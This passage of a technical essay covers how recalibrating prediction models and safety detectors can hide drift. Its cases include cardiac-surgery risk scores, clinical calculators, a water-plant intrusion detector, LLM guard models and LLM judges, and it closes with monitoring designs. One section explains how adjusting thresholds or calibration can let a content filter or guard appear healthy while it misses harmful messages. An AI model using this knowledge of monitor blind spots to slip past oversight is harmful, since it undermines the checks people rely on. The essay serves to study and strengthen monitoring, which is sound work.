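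The polymer plant example supports MacGregor's criticism of control without monitoring. The controller compensated for a faulty valve and poor heat transfer, and the staff found both problems because they used a chart to track what the controller left uncorrected. But the example doesn't support giving up control, since the adjustments made the resin more consistent while the staff looked for the causes.

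The lack of an alert is harder to justify for the retrained risk models. Retraining restored calibration in many of the runs with a small shift, and the monitor correctly reported no lasting calibration error. But this did not show that the model was as useful as before, and the calculated fall in AUC from 0.82 to 0.70 suggests that it was not. The calibration chart also did not account for the retrained nausea model's low AUC. For an ordinary calibration layer, the lack of an alert can indicate successful maintenance only if the drift has left discrimination intact, as label shift does.

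Some engineers delay the correction on purpose to avoid choosing between the two aims. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a monitor for ship motors that corrects for slow drift but leaves the most recent errors out of the correction, so that it doesn't mask real faults. In the oven, a delay of five readings would give the CUSUM chart five full errors of 10 degrees. The chart would signal at the second reading, as it would without a controller, but the oven would stay too cold for longer. A calibration layer with such a delay would give wrong probabilities for longer after every change.

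An oven's controller can compensate for a worn seal only until the heater reaches full power. If the seal keeps wearing after that, the temperature drops, and even a chart that had missed the wear until then will signal. A calibration layer has no such limit, because it can keep its output calibrated even after the base model's scores have become random.

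## Recalibrated prediction models in medicine

The logistic EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery from factors such as age, other illnesses, the condition of the heart and the type of operation. It is based on the records of 19,030 patients from 128 centres in eight European countries. Doctors use the score to advise patients, and auditors use it to judge results so that surgeons who take on sicker patients don't look worse for it.

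By the early 2000s, the logistic EuroSCORE predicted far too many deaths. Bhatti, Grayson and colleagues (2006), in *The logistic EuroSCORE in cardiac surgery*, compared its predictions with the results of 9,995 operations in northwest England. The average predicted risk was 5.7%, but only 3.3% of the patients died. The AUC was 0.79, so the model still ranked patients by risk fairly well.

The model overpredicted mortality by a growing margin between 2001 and 2011. Heart surgery patients in England and Wales became older and fewer of them needed only a bypass, so the average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% because surgery and aftercare had improved. Deaths fell from about three quarters of the predicted number to 37%, while the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

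Much of this was concept shift that doesn't change how patients rank by risk, since almost everyone's odds of dying fell. When Hickey let the model's coefficients change with new data, the intercept fell steadily along with mortality. The weight of urgent surgery stayed about the same, but poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than in the original model.

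Applying the same correction to all patients cannot account for such changes. For an otherwise healthy 83-year-old having a first bypass operation, the EuroSCORE gave a risk of 4.2%. Multiplying this by 0.53, the factor that matched predictions to deaths in northwest England between 2002 and 2005, gives 2.2%. A new model based on those hospitals' patients gave 1.8%.

### How an outdated model flatters surgeons

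Auditors judge surgeons by the observed-to-expected ratio of deaths, which is too low for everybody if the model predicts too many.

Between April 2002 and March 2005, 3.1% of heart surgery patients in northwest England died, while the EuroSCORE predicted 5.8%. If a surgeon there had typical patients and 4.5% of them died, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths would be 4.5 ÷ 5.8 = 0.78. That looks like a good result, but the surgeon's death rate would be 45% above the regional average.

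The region's real figures show the same effect. With the original EuroSCORE, all but one of the surgeons appeared better than the regional average, and none exceeded the upper 95% limit. When every predicted risk was multiplied by 0.53, three surgeons exceeded it. With a factor of 0.58, which came from the slightly earlier data of Bhatti and colleagues, two of those three returned to the acceptable range. The AUC was 0.80 with or without the correction, so it did not reveal the problem. Bhatti and colleagues advised hospitals to recalibrate the EuroSCORE before taking reassurance from it.

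An auditor who uses the observed-to-expected ratio assumes that the model is right and attributes a low ratio to good surgery. Someone who uses the same ratio to monitor the model assumes that the surgery has not changed and attributes a low ratio to drift. Recalibrating the model treats the whole average difference as model error, whatever its real cause.

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that EuroSCORE II appeared in 2012, some 13 years after the original. It was better calibrated at first, but it also came to predict too many deaths. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* covers 103,404 operations in the Netherlands, where the quarterly observed-to-expected ratio varied between 0.50 and 0.95 while the AUC never fell below 0.82. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and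 Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a EuroSCORE 3 now exists to recalibrate the predictions again.

### When the benchmark moves with the hospitals

Frequent refitting prevents a benchmark from becoming too lenient, but it removes any change that all hospitals share. The table shows an invented hospital that has a constant mix of patients and is too small to affect the national average.

| | National death rate | Hospital's death rate | Ratio, benchmark from year 1 | Ratio, benchmark refitted every year |
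|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4% | 5% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Year 5, care improves everywhere | 3% | 3.75% | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Year 5, care worsens everywhere | 5% | 6.25% | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Year 5, care worsens only at this hospital | 4% | 6.25% | 1.56 | 1.56 |

If care improves everywhere, the old benchmark makes the hospital look better than expected, although its death rate is still 25% above the national one. The refitted benchmark corrects this, but it gives a ratio of 1.25 whether care across the country has improved, worsened or stayed the same.

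The American College of Surgeons runs a large audit programme, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (ACS NSQIP), which sends participating hospitals a report twice a year comparing them with similar institutions. The Hospitalist explains that the programme keeps updating its benchmarks to reflect current practice, so a hospital cannot use them to tell whether it has improved against a fixed standard.

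*Improved Surgical Outcomes for ACS NSQIP Hospitals Over Time* makes the same point about changes across the whole programme and describes a way to avoid the problem. The researchers built models from all the data for 2006 to 2013, instead of a new model for each report, and followed each hospital's observed-to-expected ratio over the years. This common standard made a long-term improvement in surgical outcomes visible.

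The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) publishes a mortality ratio for hospitals and periodically refits the underlying models as deaths become rarer. CIHI (2019) warned that the latest refit would raise every hospital's ratio and that nobody should compare the new values with the old ones. It also recalculated five years of results on the new baseline, which keeps the trend visible for that period.

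The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) divides the number of infections that patients catch in hospital by a predicted number. It told hospitals that their ratios for 2022 might move closer to 1 under a new baseline, because that baseline came from national data for the same year. If infections were unusually common in 2022, the higher level would become the baseline.

Heart surgery registries face the same choice. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons in the United States updates the models in its risk calculator every three months, according to DAIC (2023). Every quarter, it also rescales expected events so that the ratio of observed to expected events across its registry equals 1, but it distinguishes the rescaled ratio from the original. The British audit compares each hospital with the national average. HQIP's *Adult Cardiac Surgery (NACSA) Context Page* describes a chart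 with 99.8% limits, and a hospital within those limits counts as no different from the average. If survival fell equally everywhere, no hospital would cross the limits.

This is acceptable for finding hospitals that do worse than others, which is the main purpose of such comparisons. Jenkins and colleagues generally favour continual updating but make an exception for comparative audit, because it needs a standard method of adjusting for differences between patients.

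By analogy, if several hospitals shared a calibration layer, it would hide drift that affects all of them from anyone comparing the hospitals, but it would not hide drift at only one.

### Recalibration compared with refitting

When a model guides treatment, an outdated probability can cause immediate harm. Jenkins and colleagues argue that occasional checks come too late, since doctors may already have made wrong decisions. Even a new model can be out of date. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model built on data from all five years is calibrated to the middle of that period.

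Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested ways to update such a model. They fitted a logistic regression for death within a year of a lung transplant to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, then applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first group to 13.2% in the second. The table shows the results of updating the model every quarter, using patients from either the latest quarter or the last eight.

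| Strategy | Coefficients re-estimated | Brier score, 1 / 8 quarters | AUC, 1 / 8 quarters | Calibration slope, 1 / 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.113 / 0.113 | 0.605 / 0.608 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 / 0.113 | 0.601 / 0.607 | 0.77 / 0.92 |
| Complete refit | 15 | 0.118 / 0.113 | 0.570 / 0.602 | 0.02 / 0.76 |

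An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the 15 coefficients in a complete refit. That was far too few, and refitting on one quarter made the ranking worse. With eight quarters of data, refitting only matched recalibration. Recalibration worked well with a single quarter.

The AUC was about 0.60 before and after recalibration, so the model was never good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have produced a Brier score of 0.115, which is better than the model's score without updates and only slightly worse than the scores of the recalibrated versions.

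Levy and colleagues consider this kind of test too optimistic. Schnellinger and colleagues used one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, but those outcomes are not available until a year after the transplant.

Levy and colleagues allowed for the delay in their COVID-19 survival calculator by waiting 28 days for outcomes before each update. Mortality was 23% among patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, whose data they used to build and first test the model, and 11% among later patients. This drop of 12 percentage points nearly equals the calibration error without updates, 0.119. Adjusting the intercept alone reduced the error to 0.021.

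Recalibration barely changed the AUC, which the researchers also tracked, but more extensive updates could lower it. For a boosted-tree version of the calculator, the AUC was 0.762 without updates, 0.759 with a new intercept and 0.736 when they rebuilt the model from all candidate predictors.

Recalibration also made the calculator more useful for decisions. Without updates, the net benefit was negative over a wide range of thresholds, so doctors would have done better to ignore the predictions and treat everyone the same way. Updating the calculator made the net benefit generally positive.

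### A new treatment

In both the transplant and COVID-19 studies, the main change was a fall in mortality. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues simulated this kind of drift, and also a kind that affects the ranking, in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023). They generated 600 datasets for each scenario and updated the models every quarter. They measured discrimination with the C-index, a version of the AUC for survival times.

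When the yearly event rate fell from 5% to 2%, the C-index in the last quarter was 0.81 with every method, including no updating. Without updates, only calibration got worse, and a new intercept was enough to restore it.

In another scenario, a new treatment became available, first to the oldest patients and to those with a particular illness. The original model had no variable for the treatment, so a treated and an untreated patient with the same risk factors got the same score. Over the next four quarters, the recalibrated model's C-index was 0.82, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.72, the same as without updates. Refitting with the treatment as a new variable gave 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.76, and so did a Bayesian update.

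Recalibration reduced the calibration error. In a version of the new-treatment scenario with fewer data, the calibration intercept, which should be zero, was between −0.58 and −1.18 without updates and between −0.25 and −0.33 with quarterly recalibration. A monitor that tracked only this number would have shown a much smaller problem, although the ranking was as poor as before.

When data were scarce and the treatment also went to patients with the illness, Tanner and colleagues could refit the model in only 5% of the datasets at first and in 32% by the last update. In this case, recalibrated models were better calibrated than refitted ones, and models updated with the Bayesian method were better calibrated than either.

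They also updated a model of death from COVID-19 using the records of a million British adults, and recalibration failed badly once. After the model's intercept was re-estimated on data from August to October 2020, a quiet period between waves, the calibration intercept for the following three months was 3.16, which corresponds to roughly 24 times as many deaths as the model predicted. Without any update, it was 0.56, or not quite twice as many. The refitted model, which could use local infection rates as a new predictor, had a calibration intercept of almost zero. The C-index was 0.94 with and without recalibration, so a monitor of discrimination alone would have missed the failure.

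### Ten years of surgery at Veterans Affairs

*Emerging algorithmic bias* follows a recalibrated system for much longer. The data cover 1,739,666 operations on 1,041,947 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2013 and 2023. The researchers trained separate random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery.

The researchers never retrained the forests. When ADWIN detected growing errors on a dynamic calibration curve, a statistical procedure chose the smallest change that would help, if any: a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a more flexible curve. Each updated model was therefore a fixed base model with a calibration layer that could change. The researchers ran the updated models alongside the originals and compared the two every quarter.

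| Outcome | AUC in 2013 | Recalibrations | Calibration with updates | Accuracy with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.877 | 2 (2014, 2018) | Stable | Not restored |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.760 | 6 (two in 2014, one each in 2017 and 2018, two in 2020) | At least about as good as in 2013 | At least about as good as in 2013 |
| Pneumonia | 0.851 | 4 (2014, 2016, two in 2020) | Stable | Not restored |

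The researchers measured discrimination every quarter, but the article itself gives AUC values only for 2013. But a new intercept or a positive slope could not have repaired a loss of ranking accuracy within a quarter, and the monitor that triggered the updates tracked only calibration.

Accuracy here means the share of correct yes-or-no predictions at a fixed threshold, such as a risk of 8.8% for readmission. For death and pneumonia, calibration recovered but accuracy did not. This could mean that discrimination weakened, but accuracy at a fixed threshold also changes with the mix of patients.

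The original readmission model's sensitivity, the share of readmissions it predicted, had improved over the years, but recalibration lowered it below its initial value. The likely reason is that readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations, so the original model increasingly overestimated risk and put more patients above the threshold. Correcting the overestimate moved many of them back below it.

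### Gaps by race and sex

The researchers did not use race as an input, and they designed every update to calibrate the models well for the whole population. They compared the models' performance for Black and White patients and for women and men.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Race, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Widened, although both groups improved |
| Race, accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |
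| Race, calibration, all outcomes | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |
| Sex, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned almost to its initial size |
| Sex, accuracy, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Sex, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable benefit |
| Sex, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so was wider than without updates in later years |

In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed because calibration deteriorated for men, whose predictions had been better calibrated at the start, and stayed stable for women. Recalibration helped men more and so preserved the gap. For readmission, recalibration helped both sexes, but it again helped men more, and the gap tended to be larger than without updates, though not significantly so.

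The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both racial groups but further for Black patients, and recalibration did not close the gap. The calibration gap between the groups hardly changed until 2023, when it grew for pneumonia and readmission. Before then, a team that checked only calibration by race would have missed the accuracy gap.

These results are exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. Racial groups other than Black and White patients were too small for quarterly comparisons.

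### How a correct average hides a subgroup

About 91% of the veterans' operations were on men. A single correction for all patients can do little for a small group, such as the women.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 900 men and 100 women, which is correct for both groups. The women's actual risk then rises to 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 110 now have the event, so an updating layer raises the predicted risk to 11% for everyone. The overall calibration error is zero again, but the prediction is still 9 percentage points too low for women and is now 1 point too high for men.

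More generally, if a group makes up a share *w* of the patients with a given score, the layer corrects only a share *w* of that group's drift. It also adds an error of *w* times the drift to the other patients' predictions, which were right before the correction.

Drift in opposite directions can leave even less evidence. If the men's risk falls to 9% and the women's rises to 19%, there are still 81 + 19 = 100 events. The layer's intercept and slope stay the same, so logging them would not reveal the drift. The monitor shows perfect calibration even though the women's risk is almost twice what the model predicts.

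Checking each group separately reveals both problems, but it takes more time. At Veterans Affairs there were about 3,700 operations on women per quarter. Women's death rate was below the overall 1%, so fewer than 40 died in a typical quarter. Chance alone commonly changes such a number by about six, so an increase of a fifth in one quarter would be hard to recognise. Even in 2013, the 95% interval for the difference in the mortality model's AUC between women and men ran from −0.22 to 0.12.

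A single correction can also work well for every group. Levy and colleagues checked their recalibrated COVID-19 model separately by virus variant, sex, and race and ethnicity, and found only small differences. A common correction is enough if drift affects all groups similarly, as the fall in COVID-19 mortality probably did.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

All these comparisons treat recorded outcomes as the truth about a patient's risk, but a useful warning can change the outcome. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. If a patient's predicted risk is high, the clinician may arrange an appointment within five days of discharge.

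Treating patients with high scores prevents some of the predicted readmissions, which makes positive predictions look less reliable than they are and negative predictions look more reliable. Recalibrating the layer on these outcomes then makes it understate risk.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's patients each have a 40% risk of readmission without an appointment, and an appointment halves that risk. Clinicians arrange appointments for 80% of patients whose displayed risk is above 30%. The calibration layer refits after every round, using only that round's outcomes.

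| Round | Displayed risk | Appointments | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 160 | 48 (24%) |
| 2 | 24% | 0 | 80 (40%) |
| 3 | 40% | 160 | 48 (24%) |

In the first round, the appointments prevent 32 readmissions, and the layer lowers the displayed risk to 24%. That is below the threshold, so nobody gets an appointment in the second round and readmissions rise again. The displayed risk is wrong every time, even though the base model has not drifted.

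If the clinicians' threshold were 20%, the system would stabilize. The displayed risk would be 24%, so the appointments would continue, and 24% of the patients would return to hospital. A calibration monitor would detect no problem, because the forecast would be correct under current care. But using it to decide who needs an appointment would be dangerous, because the risk without one is still 40%. A manager looking for savings might well consider 24% low and cancel these patients' appointments.

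Treatment also distorts the signals that recalibration does not remove. Suppose the hospital has another 800 patients with a risk of 5%, who never get an appointment. Once the appointments begin, the model's AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.69 and the slope of the layer falls from 1 to 0.71. The model is still as good as ever at finding the patients who need help, though both changes look like a loss of skill. If its skill also declined, the outcomes alone would not show how much of the fall was due to treatment.

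To separate the two, the hospital has to decide which risk the model should predict. Feng and colleagues define a separate prediction for each treatment option, with and without the appointment, and compare each one with what would happen under that option. Estimating this from ordinary records requires adjusting for each patient's chance of getting the appointment, and it requires that some high-risk patients go without one. If every patient with a high score gets an appointment, the records contain no outcomes for estimating their untreated risk. The same gap delayed alarms in the simulations of doctors who trusted a model. The alternative is to assign appointments at random, where that is ethical.

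Other feedback works in the opposite direction. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model earlier gave that patient a high risk. The prediction then helps cause the readmission. Recalibration would raise the displayed risk to match the higher readmission rate, and the score would appear more accurate the more staff relied on it when deciding whom to readmit.

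## Recalibrated safety detectors and language-model judges

Some of the models that operators recalibrate are themselves safety detectors. A content filter scores messages for harm, and an intrusion detector scores a plant's sensor readings for signs of an attack. Each raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. Operators usually set the threshold to keep false alarms at a rate their staff can handle, and they raise it when false alarms become too common. Setting it this way requires only recent normal cases, which are plentiful, and no examples of the events the detector is supposed to find.

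Raising a threshold by one point has the same effect as a calibration layer that subtracts one point from every score. If operators reset the threshold whenever the false-alarm rate leaves its target, the rate always returns to the target, however good the detector is. A detector that has gotten worse then misses more events, which nobody notices unless they check for missed events. Adaptive conformal prediction also holds an error rate at its target, but there the loss of skill shows in the size of the prediction sets.

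Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 are harmful. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 falsely flags 1% of harmless messages and catches about 75% of harmful ones. Then topics and vocabulary change, and the mean for harmful messages drops to 1. The same threshold still falsely flags 1% of harmless messages, but it now catches only about 9% of harmful ones. The table also includes a second kind of drift, in which the mean for harmless messages rises from 0 to 1 while the mean for harmful messages stays at 3.

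| | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful messages caught (of 200) | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 2.33 | 98 | 150 | 248 |
| Harmful scores fall, false-alarm rate held | 2.33 | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Harmful scores fall, number of flags held | 2.01 | 217 | 31 | 248 |
| Harmless scores rise, threshold left alone | 2.33 | 906 | 150 | 1,056 |
| Harmless scores rise, false-alarm rate held | 3.33 | 98 | 74 | 172 |

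When the scores of harmful messages fall, the false-alarm rate doesn't reveal the change, but the number of flags drops by more than half. If a team lowers the threshold to keep its reviewers busy, it loses that sign too. The reviewers could still notice that only 13% of the flagged messages are harmful, down from 60%.

When the scores of harmless messages rise, a fixed threshold produces nine times as many false alarms, which is hard to overlook. Resetting the threshold removes this warning of drift and also halves the number of harmful messages caught. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it falls with both kinds of drift, from 0.98 to 0.76 in one case and 0.92 in the other.

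### A new threshold for an old detector

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of recalibration in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, using data from a small but fully working water-treatment plant built for security research. They trained a neural network on data from normal operation in 2015 to predict the readings of 51 sensors and actuators, and used its average prediction error as the anomaly score.

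The alarm rule used only increases in the score from one ten-second interval to the next. The researchers set a conformal threshold, based on scores from a separate stretch of normal data, so that about 1 in 1,000 normal intervals would exceed it. That is roughly one false alarm every three hours, if later normal data resemble that stretch. On the 2015 recordings, the detector raised an alarm for 20 of the 41 staged attacks. Five of the 41 had no physical effect on the plant.

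With the same threshold, false alarms rose to about 1 in 100 intervals on attack-free data from 2017, or three to four an hour. The same few sensors kept triggering them, which suggested drift. Koistinen and colleagues then left the network unchanged, recalibrated the threshold on the 2017 data and applied it to recordings from 2019, which contained 11 attacks in about eight hours. The false-alarm rate returned to its target, but the detector could no longer find attacks.

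Someone who tracked only the false-alarm rate would have seen a problem in 2017 and a recovery in 2019. This is a measured case of a recalibrated safety detector that appeared to work while it was failing. The case is weaker evidence that the new threshold caused the misses, because a network retrained on the 2017 data also kept its false-alarm rate on target and failed to detect the 2019 attacks effectively.

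A version that monitored network traffic gave a similar result. Recalibration and retraining both kept false alarms low, but the models detected only 2 of 6 attacks. This is weak evidence of decline, since the original model had detected only about half of the attacks in 2015. The prediction errors are stronger evidence, because they had grown by December 2019 even though the false-alarm rate was still on target. An alarm rule based on sudden increases is poorly suited to finding such growth, because an error that triples over a thousand intervals hardly changes from one to the next.

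Koistinen and colleagues argue that a new threshold can deal with drift in the inputs, for example from ageing sensors, but that concept drift always requires retraining. So when recalibration fails, they take this as indirect evidence of concept drift, perhaps from a changed plant configuration. That explanation is plausible, but the failure alone doesn't establish it. In the message filter, resetting the threshold after the scores of harmless messages shifted halved the number of detections, although the harmful messages had not changed.

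They also recommend using the false-alarm rate to monitor a model over time. This worked in 2017 because the threshold was still the one set in 2015. After a recalibration, the rate can reveal only drift that happens later and affects normal data.

### Classifiers that screen conversations

Many chatbots have a guard model, a second language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found most of them overconfident. Even the best had an average ECE of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses.

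They then fitted a temperature for each guard on one small benchmark and applied that temperature to all the other benchmarks, much as an operator might apply a fixed calibration layer to new traffic. The gains were small and uneven. On responses, the average ECE of the original Llama Guard fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but the ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the responses. In a set of adversarial conversations, Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% for Qwen's responses and 39.4% for Zephyr's. An operator who replaces the chatbot may therefore need to recalibrate the guard, even if the guard itself has not changed.

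Batch calibration, another correction in the same study, is closer to an updating layer. Without using labels, it averages the guard's probabilities over a batch of current messages, divides each message's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by those averages, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the guard gives every message in a batch a 90% chance of being harmful, the correction changes them all to 50%, so a sudden wave of harmful messages would look like a batch of uncertain ones.

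The measurements fit this arithmetic. On a benchmark that contains only harmful prompts, batch calibration raised the ECE of Llama Guard 3 from 7.6% to 24.9% and that of WildGuard from 4.4% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method fails when the mix of safe and unsafe content is uneven. They applied it to whole benchmarks at once rather than to a stream of messages, so its effect on a monitor is inferred from the formula.

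A well-calibrated model can still miss many harmful items, even without drift. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guards on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (0.127) but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones, a difference the overall figure doesn't show.

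Hu also fitted one temperature for each of the six general-purpose models, which reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Because a temperature changes neither the decisions nor the ranking, a team that judged its filter by ECE would have recorded a large improvement even though the filter still let through the same messages.

Temperature scaling also cannot correct for label shift, such as the change in the share of harmful items between a balanced benchmark and real traffic. If a detector's score of 90% is accurate when half of the items are harmful, the same score corresponds to a risk of only about 16% when 2% of the items are harmful.

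Newer guards vary widely in calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own guard and less reliable confidence for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, although both are among the strongest classifiers tested. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a score had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. A guard that first writes out its reasoning put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, leaving almost no room to adjust a threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches), a loss that the false-alarm rate would not have shown.

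The labels used to fit a correction may be uncertain too, since people often disagree about what is harmful. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found that temperatures fitted on majority votes left models too confident wherever annotators disagreed. The effect was much larger for language than for images, though the study did not test safety classifiers. A monitor that uses the same majority votes would not detect this overconfidence.

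### Judges that move between tasks

Developers also use language models as judges, which estimate whether another model's answer is correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests whether a correction fitted on one kind of task still works on another. Its eight domains include school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming, with 40 items in each. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For every ordered pair of domains, the researchers fitted corrections on 24 labelled answers from one domain and tested them on 24 from the other. With two models supplying the answers, there were 1,176 transfers between domains.

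The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight small judges. Before correction, their average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always predicting 50%.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – | 0.611 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the old domain | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% | 0.588 |
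| Temperature, fitted on the old domain | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% | 0.611 |
| Temperature, fitted on all domains except the new one | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% | 0.611 |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% | 0.611 |

The best correction cut the ECE by about a third, but the judges remained poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling lowered the AUC slightly because its slope was almost zero in a fifth of the fits, which gave nearly every answer the same score.

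Outdated corrections harmed better judges more. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the old domain made 55% of the transfers worse. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score by 0.052. Fitting the same method on 16 new labels instead lowered the score by 0.052.

The accuracy gap, meaning the difference between two domains in the share of answers that are correct, cannot predict such failures in general. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a score of 25% and the other half 75%, and both scores match the share of correct answers in the old domain. In one new domain, they still match. In another, the rates are reversed, so 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones are correct. Half of all answers are correct in every domain, so the accuracy gap is zero both times, but the calibration error is 0 in the first new domain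 and 0.5 in the second.

If a correction had the right average score in the old domain, its calibration error in the new one is at least the accuracy gap minus the change in the average score. For instance, if the share of correct answers falls by 40 points and the average score by only 10, the error is at least 30 points. The researchers use this minimum in a test that rejects a correction when the minimum, after allowing for sampling error, exceeds a chosen tolerance, though a correction that passes may still be bad.

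The test needs far too many labels. With 16 labels per domain, the margins were so wide that it rejected nothing in 2,688 checks. Even with 1,024 labels, it found only 13% of the bad corrections in simulations. The gap was also a poor informal guide. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The error of the raw scores on 16 labelled answers predicted how the corrected scores would perform more reliably on both sets of answers.

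Improving the probabilities sometimes made decisions worse. When the researchers accepted every answer with a score of at least 50%, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The expected cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728 because the correction had pushed many scores below the unchanged threshold.

### What is known about deployed systems

There appears to be no published case of a calibration layer hiding drift in a deployed language-model safety system. The guard studies compare benchmarks and the judge study compares tasks, but none of them follows a system over time. The water-plant data span four years, but they come from a testbed, and the detector is not a language model. The mathematics and these related cases still imply that a calibration layer could hide drift in a chatbot's guard.

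Documenting hidden drift would require the raw scores, the corrected scores and reliable labels for the same traffic over several months. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) explains that privacy rules and contracts often make the labels impossible to get. Operators can see a guard's decisions, but nobody may read the messages to check whether those decisions were right. Estimates from a second model are no substitute, since even the best in the paper had an expected calibration error of about 0.21 on unfamiliar data.

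On the 13 public datasets that Faulkner and colleagues used, three guards wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless inputs and missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones. Users may complain when a guard blocks a harmless message, but a missed harmful message usually prompts no complaint. An operator without labels could therefore keep adjusting such a guard to reduce complaints and never learn that it misses about half of harmful inputs.

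## Monitoring designs and rules for corrected models

When a calibration layer removes evidence of drift from its output, most of that evidence still exists elsewhere in the system and is easy to collect. Apparently no one has published a test of a monitor that combines all of it, so the case for the design below rests on the mathematics of calibration, simulations of delayed alarms, and practice in other fields.

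The base model in the earlier example scores half of all cases at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1. These scores match the event rates until drift moves the rates to 60% and 40%. An updating calibration layer then changes the outputs to 0.6 and 0.4.

### Raw scores and an unchanged reference version

The system should store the raw output, the corrected output, the layer version and, later, the outcome for every case. After the drift, the ECE in this log is 0.30 for the raw scores and 0 for the corrected ones, so the base model has got worse and the layer is compensating. A low ECE for the raw scores and a high one for the corrected scores would point to a bad refit. Many base models are miscalibrated from the start, so the team should compare the raw scores' calibration with what it was at launch.

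Logging requires some storage and, if an outside company supplies the model, a contract that gives access to the raw scores. It fails if the log covers only some cases. In their work on feedback loops, Feng and colleagues point out that clinicians may consult a model only for difficult cases, or earlier in a hospital stay than its developers intended. If those habits change, the log will show drift even though the patients and the model are the same.

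The team should also keep a reference version, which is the base model and layer as they were at launch. It scores every new case, but nobody acts on its scores. If the base model is locked, the team only has to apply the launch layer to the logged raw scores. If developers retrain the base model, they also have to keep the old one and its data feeds running.

The reference version exposes small updates that add up. In the example, its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.33 no matter how many times the live version has been refit. But the outcomes still depend on decisions people made using the live version, so treatment can distort the comparison.

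An operator who rents a hosted model may be unable to freeze it. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 answered radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference may be ordinary randomness, but an operator can't use a hosted model as a fixed reference if the provider can change it.

### The layer's own movement

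After each refit, the team should chart how much the layer's slope and intercept have changed since the last refit and since launch. This recommendation is based on an analogy with factory charts of the control action, because there appears to be no published test on a calibration layer.

The change since launch matters most when drift is slow. If the event rates in the example move in thirty steps of one percentage point, with a refit after each, no refit changes the slope by more than 0.05. An alarm set at 0.1 per refit would never go off, even though the slope falls from 1 to 0.18.

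The sum of all the steps, ignoring their direction, is also useful. In the earlier readmissions example, appointments made a displayed risk alternate between 40% and 24%, and the intercept returned to its starting point at every second refit. After ten refits its net change would be zero, but the steps would add up to about 7.5.

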